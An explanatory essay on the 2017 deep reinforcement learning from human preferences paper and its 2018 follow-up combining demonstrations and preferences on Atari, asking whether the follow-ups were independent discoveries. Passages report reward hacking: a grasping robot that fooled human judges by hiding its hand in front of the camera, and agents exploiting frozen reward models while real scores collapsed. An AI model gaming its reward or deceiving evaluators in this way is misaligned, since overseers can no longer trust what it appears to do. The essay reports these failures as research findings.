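# How independent were the 2017–2018 follow-ups to deep reinforcement learning from human preferences?

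## What the 2017 paper did, and what would count as an independent match

Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences is a method for training an artificial agent without writing a formula for its goal. A person watches pairs of short video clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. A neural network is trained on those choices to predict how good the agent's behaviour is, and the agent practises until its behaviour scores highly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the method to train agents to play Atari video games and move simulated robots. The six authors worked at two AI companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, and made the paper public on 12 June 2017.

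Several papers with similar-looking results followed over the next two years. If other groups reached those results without having heard of the June paper, the idea would probably have turned up soon even if the paper's six authors had worked on something else. But if every group got the idea from that paper or its authors, even a large number of follow-ups is weak evidence that it would have turned up without them.

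### Rewards, and why anyone would want to learn them

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network with many layers, which can work from raw input such as the pixels on a screen. A programmer ordinarily writes the reward function, the rule that assigns the rewards.

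For some goals, nobody knows how to write a reward function. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation may reward behaviour that nobody wanted. An agent can instead learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task, by imitating them or working out a reward from them. But a person cannot easily demonstrate how to move a body that has many joints and looks nothing like a human one. Judging is easier, because someone who could never steer such a body through a backflip can still see which of two attempts came closer.

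The experiments used two standard test beds. In the Arcade Learning Environment, a program plays old Atari games from the screen image, with the game score as the reward. MuJoCo is a physics simulator used for tasks in which jointed figures have to hop, walk, swim or reach for a target, and the usual rewards depend on distances, positions and velocities. Because both test beds come with a known reward, the authors could hide it from the agent during training and use it afterwards to measure the agent's performance.

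### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Three processes run side by side. In one, the agent acts, at first at random, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains its policy. Unusually, the reward comes from a second neural network, the reward model, which Christiano and colleagues call the reward predictor. They used advantage actor-critic for Atari and trust region policy optimization for the robots. Both algorithms adjust the policy directly, which works fairly well when the reward keeps changing during training, as it does here.

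Meanwhile the program cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or says they can't tell. The program discards the "can't tell" answers and stores the rest.

The remaining process fits the reward model to the stored answers. People never give a number, so the authors needed a rule that links numbers to choices, and they took it from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write σ¹ and σ² for the two clips, o and a for the observation and action at each step t, and r̂ for the reward that the model assigns to a single step. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

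$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is the exponential of that clip's summed predicted rewards, divided by the total of the same exponentials for both clips. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

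Training then adjusts the reward model so that the answers people actually gave become as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{D} \left( \mu_1 \log p_1 + \mu_2 \log p_2 \right)$$

Here the sum runs over D, the database of answers. For each pair of clips, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities that the person prefers the first clip and the second, and μ₁ and μ₂ encode the answer. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person chose the second, the values swap. For a tie, both values are one half.

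Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 over the first clip and 1 over the second. The formula gives e²/(e² + e), or about a 73% probability that a person chooses the first clip. To allow for human error, the authors assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which changes the prediction to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71%. If the person chooses the first clip, this comparison adds about 0.35 to the loss (the negative logarithm of 0.71). If the person chooses the second, it adds about 1.23, and training narrows the gap between the two sums or reverses it. The allowance matters most when the sums are far apart, because it keeps the predicted probability from exceeding 95% and so limits how much a single mistaken choice can affect the fit.

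The formula uses only the difference between the sums, so sums of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. The comparisons therefore do not determine the zero point of the reward, and the authors normalised the model's output before passing it to the agent.

The agent's training, the collection of human comparisons and the fitting of the reward model all ran at once, so people mostly judged what the agent had recently learned to do. New behaviour produced new clips, people's answers changed the reward model, and the changed model altered the behaviour again. Christiano and colleagues normally trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers, averaged their outputs, and sent people the pairs on which the three disagreed most. They requested comparisons frequently at first and less often later.

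They also tried to keep the true reward from leaking to the agent. They painted the score display black in all seven Atari games, because a network could in theory read the reward off the screen. They also removed the signal that an episode has ended. If a run stops whenever the robot falls over, the agent gets a hint that falling is bad without anyone saying so. A later experiment that leaves out these easily overlooked precautions tests a somewhat easier problem.

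### What the experiments found

On the eight MuJoCo tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers per task came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports runs with synthetic labels, in which a program answered each comparison by reading the true reward, so that the method could be judged separately from the reliability of the people. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as effective as synthetic ones to equally effective. They did better than synthetic ones only on the four-legged "Ant", apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. Agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels slightly outperformed agents that had the true reward. The paper suggests that the learned reward may have been better shaped, meaning that it gave credit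 for behaviour that usually leads to reward, before the reward itself arrived.

The Atari games were harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* used 5,500 human answers per game. In *BeamRider* and *Pong*, synthetic labels came close to ordinary reinforcement learning or matched it with only 3,300 comparisons. In *Seaquest* and *Q\*bert* they got near it slowly, and in *Space Invaders* and *Breakout* they never did, though the agents improved a good deal. Human answers mostly did as well as synthetic ones or a little worse. With human answers the *Q\*bert* agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In *Enduro*, a driving game, the agent that learned from human answers beat the one that had the real score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so the true reward gives it little to learn from,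 but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, the announcement on DeepMind's website, named *Q\*bert* and *Breakout* as games on which the method "failed to work at all". The paper, which the same three people co-wrote, gives a slightly different account, reporting *Breakout* scores of 20, and of 50 with enough labels. The paper is the better source, but by either account the method succeeded only partly on Atari in 2017, so a follow-up could match it on the weaker games without performing very well.

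The researchers then tried goals for which no reward function existed. They taught the MuJoCo "Hopper", a one-legged figure, to do backflips in a row using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the agent needed about 70 hours of simulated experience, and that staff also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. Another 800 comparisons trained a two-legged runner to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 trained an *Enduro* agent to keep level with other cars, although the game rewards passing them. The OpenAI post also describes a failure in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to fool the evaluators by holding its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

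Some of this evidence is thin, because each result with human answers comes from a single run, while the synthetic results average three or five runs. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm did most of the labelling, spending three to five seconds per comparison and between half an hour and five hours per experiment. But one of the authors labelled two of the eight robot tasks, and the authors labelled the backflip and the other new behaviours.

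*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* also reports experiments that removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels throughout. Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training worked badly. A reward model trained only on the agent's early behaviour captures part of the goal, and the agent learns to exploit the part that is missing. In *Pong* it sometimes learned not to lose points without learning to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Leaving out the rule for choosing which pairs to show did no harm on some tasks and helped on others. On the robot tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons did much better than one that learned from numerical scores for each clip, but on Atari neither was consistently ahead. A one- or two-second clip gave the model much more information per question than a single frame did.

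Christiano and colleagues wrote that others had already considered the basic approach of learning a reward from comparisons. They named earlier papers whose steps they followed closely, and described their own contribution as scaling the approach up to deep reinforcement learning. A match here therefore means a later result in which a deep reward model learns from comparisons and trains agents on Atari or MuJoCo. That combination is called "comparison-based deep reward learning" here. The broader practice of training agents from rankings or comparisons, usually on small problems with hand-picked features, is called preference-based reinforcement learning and had been going on since about 2011.

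### Multiple discovery

The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used the word "multiples" for similar discoveries by scientists who worked independently, whether in the same month or decades apart. He took the large number of known multiples as a sign that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are paying attention to the problem. In a 1961 paper he had made the stronger claim that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in the blog series *Classics in Historiography of Science*). But in 1963 he added that the inevitability holds only under conditions that were "still poorly identified", because historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others tried and failed.

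Independent discoveries are also rarer than the famous examples suggest. *How common is independent discovery?*, a research review from New Things Under the Sun, puts the rate at roughly 2 to 3% of projects in several academic fields, and higher for ideas that are obviously going to be important. Those figures describe simultaneous work. The odds fall further once a result is public, because the people able to rediscover it are also the most likely to hear about it. That is a reason to presume that a paper that appeared a year after June 2017, in the same field and on the same games, was written with knowledge of the earlier work, unless something specific suggests otherwise.

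Much depends on what counts as the same discovery. Michaël Bikard recalls in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that critics pilloried the best-known early list of multiple discoveries, 148 cases that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published in 1922, for being vague about this. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) reproduces a passage in which the historian Thomas Kuhn discusses the conservation of energy, which several people supposedly discovered at once in the 1840s. Kuhn argued that they had not really discovered the same thing, and that the history shows the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the elements from which others soon assembled the theory. Reward learning also has such elements (a neural network for the reward, comparisons as the data, a deep agent to train), and a paper does not repeat the result just by sharing one or two of them.

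Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, searched a very large collection of physics papers for pairs from the same year that later researchers cite in the same contexts. They checked 80 highly cited candidates by hand and judged 64 to be simultaneous discoveries. Only 34 of the 64 were independent discoveries, in which the text or citations acknowledged the rival work. In the other 30, the same authors had spread one finding over several publications. Since this was true of almost half the apparent matches, comparing the author lists is the obvious first step in checking for independence.

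In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) analyzed more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as equivalent discoveries when each had displaced the same earlier reference, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. If breakthroughs were separate random events, the number of equivalent discoveries per reference should follow a Poisson distribution, in which large groups are very rare. Large groups were much more common than that. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples, as Merton thought, but that the multiples are not statistically independent. Papers that build on the same source tend to resemble each other, and can do so even if neither author has seen the other's work.

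Their leading example also shows how little we can learn from citations about who knew what. They present the 1953 papers on the structure of DNA by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling as independent siblings, although Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's laboratory before he and Crick built their model.

### Why dates are not enough, and what else to look at

A publication date gives the latest time someone could have had an idea, but it is a poor guide to when they had it or where they got it. A paper from 2018 may describe work that was under way before June 2017, and people can learn of a result well before it is public. The 2017 paper's acknowledgements thank nine people for reading drafts, so more than twice as many people knew the method in advance as are on the author list, even without counting colleagues who worked nearby.

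Structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, offers good evidence of independent work. Journals require researchers to deposit each structure in a central database before publication, and the database keeps it secret until the paper comes out, usually for two to six months. If two teams deposit the same structure before either deposit is released, neither can have copied the other's published result. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 such races, involving about 5% of all projects. They chose the field because this test is hard to carry out elsewhere. Most questions in other fields are more open-ended, judging how close two papers are takes expertise, and researchers often abandon a project once somebody else has published, leaving no trace of it. Machine learning has all three problems and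 no secret deposits, so the available evidence is author lists, acknowledgements, reference lists, released code and, occasionally, the recollection of someone who was there.

Five questions get most of the value out of that material.

1. Did any of the same people work on both papers? If so, the later one cannot be an independent discovery, however different it looks. Shared employers and draft readers count for something too, though less.

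2. Did the later group use code, data or trained models from the earlier one? Reuse settles the matter. The absence of reuse settles very little, because the 2017 paper gives the formulas, network sizes and training schedules in enough detail for a competent stranger to rebuild the method from the text.

3. Had the later authors read the 2017 paper, and when? A citation is good evidence that they knew of it by the time they finished, and no evidence that they knew of it when they began. Peter Higgs cited the paper by François Englert and Robert Brout that proposed the same mechanism for the mass of particles, and Kim and colleagues still count the two as independent. What would help is a sentence like the one they quote from a physics paper, whose authors had "recently" become aware of similar work. A method section that takes the 2017 paper as its starting point suggests the opposite.

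4. When did the work start, relative to June 2017? Evidence of a start before that date (an earlier workshop version, say, or a dated code repository) makes independence possible. It does not prove it, given that drafts circulate.

5. Is the result really the same? A group might learn a reward from numerical ratings, or from comparisons but without a deep network, or on some other kind of task. It may then be entirely independent and still not be a match.

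Even honest recollections are weak evidence on the third question. Merton collected cases of cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes a forgotten memory for a new idea. The pharmacologist Otto Loewi woke one night with the idea for the experiment that proved the chemical transmission of nerve impulses. Years later, a former student told him that he had set out the basic idea eighteen years before that night. If people can forget their own ideas, they can also forget a preprint they skimmed. Merton supposed that this happens less in teams, where somebody usually remembers.

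The answers point to one of four relationships between a later work and the 2017 paper.

| Relationship | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Some of the same people, or the same collaboration, carried the work further | Overlapping authors, shared plans or internal code |
| Reimplementation | Somebody who had read the paper or its code built the method again | A citation as the starting point, the same formulas and settings |
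| Parallel invention | Others reached the same idea without having learned it from the earlier work | A start before June 2017, no common authors, a late acknowledgement of the rival paper |
| Shared ancestry | Both works drew on the same older research, and resemble each other for that reason | Common references from before 2017, and similarities that those references explain |

These relationships can overlap. Two groups may share ancestors and also invent the last step in parallel, which is close to the pattern Li and colleagues found to be normal in science. A reimplementation can go well beyond the original, and a continuation can include a complete rebuild of the software. A successful reimplementation is good evidence that the 2017 method works outside the laboratories that produced it, but only parallel invention is evidence that the method was ripe, meaning that it would have appeared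 without those laboratories.

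## The 2018 combination of demonstrations and preferences: method and results

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, November 2018) is the follow-up closest in method to the 2017 paper. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues again fitted a deep reward model to choices between clips and trained Atari agents on it. They made two large changes: the agent first learned from recordings of a person playing the game, and it then trained with a different kind of reinforcement learning algorithm. Three of the six authors had also co-written the 2017 paper, so this was not an independent discovery, but it is a good test of how much the method depended on the details of its first version.

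The demonstrations were meant to fix two weaknesses of learning from comparisons alone. An agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the interesting parts of a game, so its clips look much alike and a person's choices between them teach it little. Comparisons also provide little information. A labeller makes about 750 an hour, each providing roughly one bit, whereas ten minutes of recorded play contain about 9,000 decisions. But demonstrations require somebody who can play, and an agent that only imitates cannot do much better than that person.

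### How an agent learns from recordings

The new agent was based on DQfD, a method that Hester, Vecerik and colleagues at DeepMind had described in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017). The 2017 preference agents adjusted their policies directly. A Q-learning agent instead estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. It then usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The value of an action should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and training reduces the mismatch between the two. A deep Q-network (DQN) makes these estimates with a neural network, and learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that it repeatedly samples.

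Recordings are awkward material for such an agent. They contain what the player did and nothing about the alternatives, so the network's estimates for untried actions are arbitrary. Each update uses the highest estimate in the next state, which means that an arbitrary high value can spread through the whole network. Hester and colleagues dealt with this by adding a margin loss:

$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\,[\,Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\,] - Q(s,a_E)$$

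Here a_E is the player's action, and ℓ is zero for that action and a fixed positive margin for every other action. Suppose the margin is 1, as in the 2018 experiments, and the network values the player's action at 2 and the best alternative at 1.5. The alternative plus the margin is 2.5, so the loss is 0.5 and training pushes the two values apart. Once the player's action leads by at least 1, the loss is zero. This loss trains the network to imitate the player, while ordinary Q-learning losses keep its estimates consistent enough for later practice to improve them. Another term discourages large network weights because the set of recordings is small.

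After this pretraining, the agent plays and adds its own experience to the buffer. When the buffer is full, new experience replaces the agent's oldest, but the demonstrations stay permanently, and a bonus makes the agent revisit them more often. DQfD had a higher mean score than pure imitation in 39 of 42 Atari games and outscored the best demonstration in 14.

DQfD used the real game score as its reward. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the score with a reward model. A replay buffer normally stores each reward with the experience that earned it, but the reward model keeps changing, so stored rewards would soon be out of date. The 2018 agent therefore stores no rewards and instead uses the current reward model to compute them whenever it draws a batch of experience from the buffer.

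### The training protocol

Training went through these steps for each game:

1. An expert game tester plays between three and nine episodes.
2. The agent pretrains on the recordings for 20,000 batches. The reward model is still untrained and outputs small random numbers, so the agent learns mainly by imitation.
3. The agent plays the game. The program cuts 500 pairs of clips from this play, each clip lasting 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds, and an annotator labels the pairs.
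4. In some experiments the program adds automatic labels, described below.
5. The reward model trains on all these labels for 50,000 batches.
6. The agent pretrains on the recordings again, for 60,000 batches. The Q-learning losses need a reward for every recorded step, and the reward model can now supply a meaningful one.
7. The agent practises for 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed. The annotator then labels new clips, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches. This step repeats 500 times, which makes 50 million agent steps.

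The automatic labels, or autolabels, require no human time. The program pairs each clip from the initial 500 pairs with a random clip from the demonstrations and marks the demonstration clip as better. This adds 1,000 comparisons, so the demonstrations train the reward model as well as the policy. The method assumes that the person plays better than a barely trained agent at every moment, which is reasonable for most games but depends on the person.

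When people did the labelling, they went through a batch of clips about every six hours. The agent completed around 12 of its 500 rounds in that time. At that pace, a full run takes roughly ten days.

The reward model used the same formula as in 2017, including the 10% allowance for random answers. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the group of three reward models and picked clips at random, because selecting pairs on which several models disagreed had brought no improvement and slowed the process down. They kept the 2017 precautions against leaking the true reward to the agents.

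### Nine games and four ways of training

All the experiments used Atari games, with no simulated robots. Six of the nine games came from the 2017 paper: *Beamrider*, *Breakout*, *Enduro*, *Pong*, *Q\*bert* and *Seaquest*. The other three, *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, are notoriously hard to explore. *Space Invaders*, the seventh game in the 2017 paper, was omitted for lack of recordings.

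For each game, Ibarz and colleagues compared pure imitation, comparisons alone, demonstrations with comparisons, and demonstrations with comparisons and autolabels. They ran each version except pure imitation, which needs no labels, with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. Most of the labels were synthetic, and they ran each experiment with synthetic labels three times. Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning labelled clips only for demonstrations with comparisons and no autolabels, at the two larger label counts, and each of those experiments ran once. The evidence about real human judgement is therefore about as limited as it was in 2017.

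The combined method outscored pure imitation in every game except *Private Eye*, and in six games it did so in every condition, even with the fewest labels. In the published abstract, Ibarz and colleagues give a more cautious figure of seven out of nine games, which agrees with their later remark about what about 1,000 comparisons could achieve.

*Private Eye* is unusual because imitation alone works so well there. Hester and colleagues had measured an average of 43,048 points for pure imitation and 42,457 for DQfD with the real score, so even a perfect reward brought no improvement. Points are also rare in the game, so many pairs of clips contain none and are labelled as ties. Training on these labels badly damaged what the agent had learned by imitation. Autolabels fixed this, and with them the agent averaged 52,000 points.

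In *Pong* and *Enduro* the agents did better than the human player, which the paper calls superhuman performance. That player, the game tester, never finished ahead in the recorded *Pong* games and never scored more than 803 in *Enduro*. Beating the tester was a low bar, but it shows that the agents had learned something beyond imitation.

### What the demonstrations added

Agents trained from comparisons alone made no progress on *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Private Eye*. In *Hero*, an agent without demonstrations gained nothing from extra labels. In *Q\*bert*, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a clear improvement, and half of them worked about as well as the full set.

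Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. At 750 labels an hour, the full schedule of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours, while recording the demonstrations took from about 12 minutes for *Breakout* to 84 minutes for *Q\*bert*. They also rescaled the scores so that random play counts as 0 and the best result in each game as 1. On that scale, the lowest score across the games with demonstrations, autolabels and 3,400 labels was higher than the median score with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

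However, demonstrations from a weak player hurt performance in some games. In *Enduro*, the agents did better without them. In *Breakout*, a strong player sends the ball through a gap in the bricks so that it bounces around behind the wall. The tester never did this, and autolabels that ranked the tester's play above the agent's lowered the score. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the margin loss during training so that the agent could surpass the demonstrator. Scores rose in *Enduro* but fell in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, because the agents in those games still needed the guidance.

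The combination was also sensitive to implementation details unrelated to the idea behind it. The researchers found by accident that blacking out the score slightly differently in the recordings than on the agent's screen reduced the agent's score to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. Anyone who rebuilt the method from the paper could easily have run into a similar problem and concluded that the method did not work.

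### The scores next to those of 2017

The version without demonstrations is the closest to a rerun of the 2017 experiments, because its main change is the agent. Ibarz and colleagues compare its scores with those from 2017. The last column of the table adds the scores Hester and colleagues reported for a similar DQN agent trained on the real game score without demonstrations.

| Game | 2018, DQN, 6,800 labels | 2018, DQN, 3,400 labels | 2017, actor-critic, 5,500 labels | 2017, actor-critic, 3,300 labels | DQN with the real score |
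|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beamrider* | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,401 |
| *Breakout* | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 275 |
| *Enduro* | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 2,200 |
| *Pong* | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| *Q\*bert* | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 | 20,694 |
| *Seaquest* | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,863 |

The larger 2018 schedule used 6,800 labels, compared with 5,500 in 2017. The results are also noisy. In *Beamrider* and *Q\*bert*, the 2018 agent did worse with twice as many labels, and in *Q\*bert*, whether it beat the 2017 agent depends on which schedule is compared. The zeros for *Enduro* must refer to synthetic labels, since the 2017 agent learned that game from human ones. The last column is only a rough guide, because it averages the best stretch of each run and the settings were not identical.

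Even so, two of the biggest gaps probably come more from the agents than from the learned rewards. The actor-critic agent of 2017 could hardly learn *Enduro* from the real score either, whereas DQN can. In *Beamrider*, DQN with the real score scored only about half as much as the actor-critic agent did with a learned reward. In *Q\*bert*, however, DQN can play well with the real score, so most of the loss must come from learning the reward or from how the agent handles a changing reward.

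Christiano and colleagues had chosen their algorithms with a changing reward in mind. Q-learning looked riskier because it bases its estimates on other estimates and reuses old experience, but it worked about as well overall. The 2018 paper's main finding about the 2017 method was therefore that reward learning from comparisons did not depend on one family of algorithms. The experiment was less informative about the reward model, whose design hardly changed.

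Even with demonstrations and autolabels, the agent trained on the learned reward usually scored lower than DQfD trained on the real score. It scored 35,000 against 106,000 in *Hero*, 3,000 against 4,640 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and 500 against 12,400 in *Seaquest*. It scored higher only in *Pong* and *Private Eye*. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because DQfD received a reward at every step, while the 6,800 labels cover at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience.

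*Seaquest* illustrates a general limit of comparisons. A label records which clip is better but not by how much, so a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. The reward model can infer the size of the difference only from other pairs that happen to fall in between. In *Seaquest*, the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air and can earn a large bonus by bringing up divers. The reward model undervalued the divers, and the small penalty for a lost game mattered less than the extra shooting time the agent gained by staying down, so the agent never learned to surface.

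### Reward hacking with a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model that had trained one successful agent could train another without further labelling. They took the final reward model from the best run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than one that had learned alongside its reward model, although it had a fully trained reward model from the start. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In these games, the predicted reward rose steadily while the real score collapsed, because the agent was repeating behaviour to which the model assigned too much reward. This is reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward through a loophole without doing what its designers wanted.

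The loophole probably comes from the timing of the predicted rewards. Over 1,000 steps, the rewards predicted by a model trained on synthetic labels generally tracked the real score well, but over 25 steps they tracked it more loosely. A model might therefore start rewarding an agent slightly before it has earned a point. The agent could then collect the reward indefinitely by staying just short of the point or repeating the approach.

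The same loopholes appear during normal training, but they do not last. Once the agent starts exploiting one, the behaviour appears in the clips, the annotator marks it down, and the next version of the reward model no longer rewards it. The researchers saw the real score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels contained errors, but they found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

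The 2018 result is more worrying than the similar failure in 2017. The 2017 reward model had seen only the agent's early play, whereas the 2018 models had learned from labels spread over a whole successful run and still failed with a new agent. The 2018 result is also less reassuring about human oversight than it may seem, because the annotator that corrected the loopholes was mostly a program with access to the true reward. Such a program cannot be fooled by appearances in the way that the people judging the simulated grasping robot were in 2017.

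### Why people's labels sometimes did worse

Human labels outperformed synthetic ones only in *Beamrider*. In most games the two did about equally well, but in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge* the human labels were clearly worse.

Ordinary mistakes explain part of this. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at that rate to synthetic labels, performance hardly fell in most games, but it did in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Points are so rare in that game that few comparisons provide information about them, and a handful of wrong labels can outweigh the correct ones.

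The larger problem was that the labellers tried to help the agent. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they rewarded it for hitting the ball more than for scoring. The reward model learned this accurately, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they marked down clips in which the character died, a penalty the game doesn't have, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created "reward pits", the paper's term for situations where the agent kept repeating the same fruitless movement.

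The instructions may have contributed. The guide that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors in 2017 described good *Breakout* play by mentioning hitting the ball first, then breaking the blocks. The 2018 contractors received the same general instruction to judge only what they saw in the clip. Clips of under two seconds often don't show a point being scored, so a conscientious labeller looks for some other sign of good play. This had helped in 2017, when rewarding progress towards overtaking taught the agent to play *Enduro*. Whether rewarding such signs helps or hurts seems to depend on whether the agent can collect the reward without doing the rest of the task.

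### What has happened since

Researchers still use the 2018 method. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) calls training on demonstrations and then refining with preferences "the current standard approach" and cites the 2018 paper for it. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) notes that chatbots such as ChatGPT learn in the same order, first imitating good human-written answers and then training on human feedback.

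Macuglia and colleagues also worked out mathematically why demonstrations save labels. They measured regret, the total amount by which the agent's choices fall short of the best policy while it is learning from comparisons. For n demonstrations and T rounds of comparisons they proved, with high probability, the bound

$$R_T \le \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\left(1+\frac{T}{n}\right)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}\right)$$

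where γ_min is the smallest non-zero probability with which the expert visits any part of the task. Both terms shrink towards zero as n grows. With T at 100, going from 100 demonstrations to 10,000 cuts the first term by a factor of about eight. The proof requires demonstrations from an expert who plays optimally, along with a finite task and known features for describing behaviour. It therefore fits *Q\*bert*, where the tester was excellent, better than *Enduro*, where the recordings held the agent back.

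The standard order, demonstrations first and then comparisons, is probably not the best one. Brown and colleagues train the reward model on both together throughout, treating every demonstration as better than anything the agent does. The 2018 autolabels also ranked demonstrations above the agent's play, but only its initial play. On four control tasks, including two MuJoCo robots, the joint method clearly beat a pipeline that learned a reward from demonstrations and then refined it with comparisons. However, that pipeline was not the 2018 algorithm, and all the feedback was synthetic. Always ranking demonstrations above the agent's behavior would also be risky with a teacher like the one in *Breakout*.

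Synthetic labels remain common. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback, from ratings to corrections, and warned that real feedback may contain biases that their simulation lacks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses only synthetic labels in its main experiments and tests labels from people separately. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a separate AI model that can interpret images compares single frames in place of a human annotator. Some work has moved beyond simulation, including *SENIOR* (2025), whose method trained robots on four real-world manipulation tasks.

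Reward hacking also remains a problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that most preference-based methods still let the agent treat a trained reward model's predictions as the truth, and proposes giving less weight to rewards on which human annotations vary. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that learn entirely from stored data, where no annotator can step in to close a loophole. Its agent gives less weight to future rewards wherever its own estimates of them differ.

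Yang and colleagues also tested their method on Atari, using comparisons from fifteen people with gaming experience. Each person made 50 comparisons per game, for a total of 750 per game. The agents averaged 257 in *Breakout*, 13,535 in *Q\*bert*, 3,478 in *Seaquest* and 17.8 in *Pong*. Except in *Pong*, these scores are well above those of the 2018 agents trained on 6,800 synthetic labels without demonstrations. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, however, because an agent that learns from stored play does not have to discover good moves for itself.

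The 2018 scores are long out of date as measures of what AI can do in these games. The best agents in that paper reached about 3,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, while the game tester scored over 32,000. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the game as a long-standing difficulty because it gives no reward for long stretches, and dates a system that succeeded across 57 Atari games to 2020.

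## The people, plans and parts behind the 2018 paper

Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of OpenAI co-wrote both the 2017 and the 2018 paper. Shared authors are enough to make the later paper a continuation, but they don't show how much of it grew out of the 2017 project, because half of the method, learning from recorded play, had its own history at DeepMind. The acknowledgements, the two companies' announcements, an interview and the technical appendices show where most of the pieces came from.

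### Authors and advisers

The three shared authors, Leike, Legg and Amodei, are listed second, fifth and last on both papers. Author order is only a convention, but machine learning papers usually list senior researchers at the end, so Legg and Amodei probably oversaw both projects. Three of the 2017 authors worked at DeepMind and three at OpenAI. In 2018, four worked at DeepMind and two at OpenAI.

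Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Miljan Martic were authors of the 2017 paper but not the 2018 one, though Ibarz and colleagues thank Martic for feedback and discussions. Christiano had turned to language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Christiano (2023) recalls planning a language-model version of the method once the first project was finished. A prototype built with Alec Radford in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano does not mention the 2018 Atari paper in that history.

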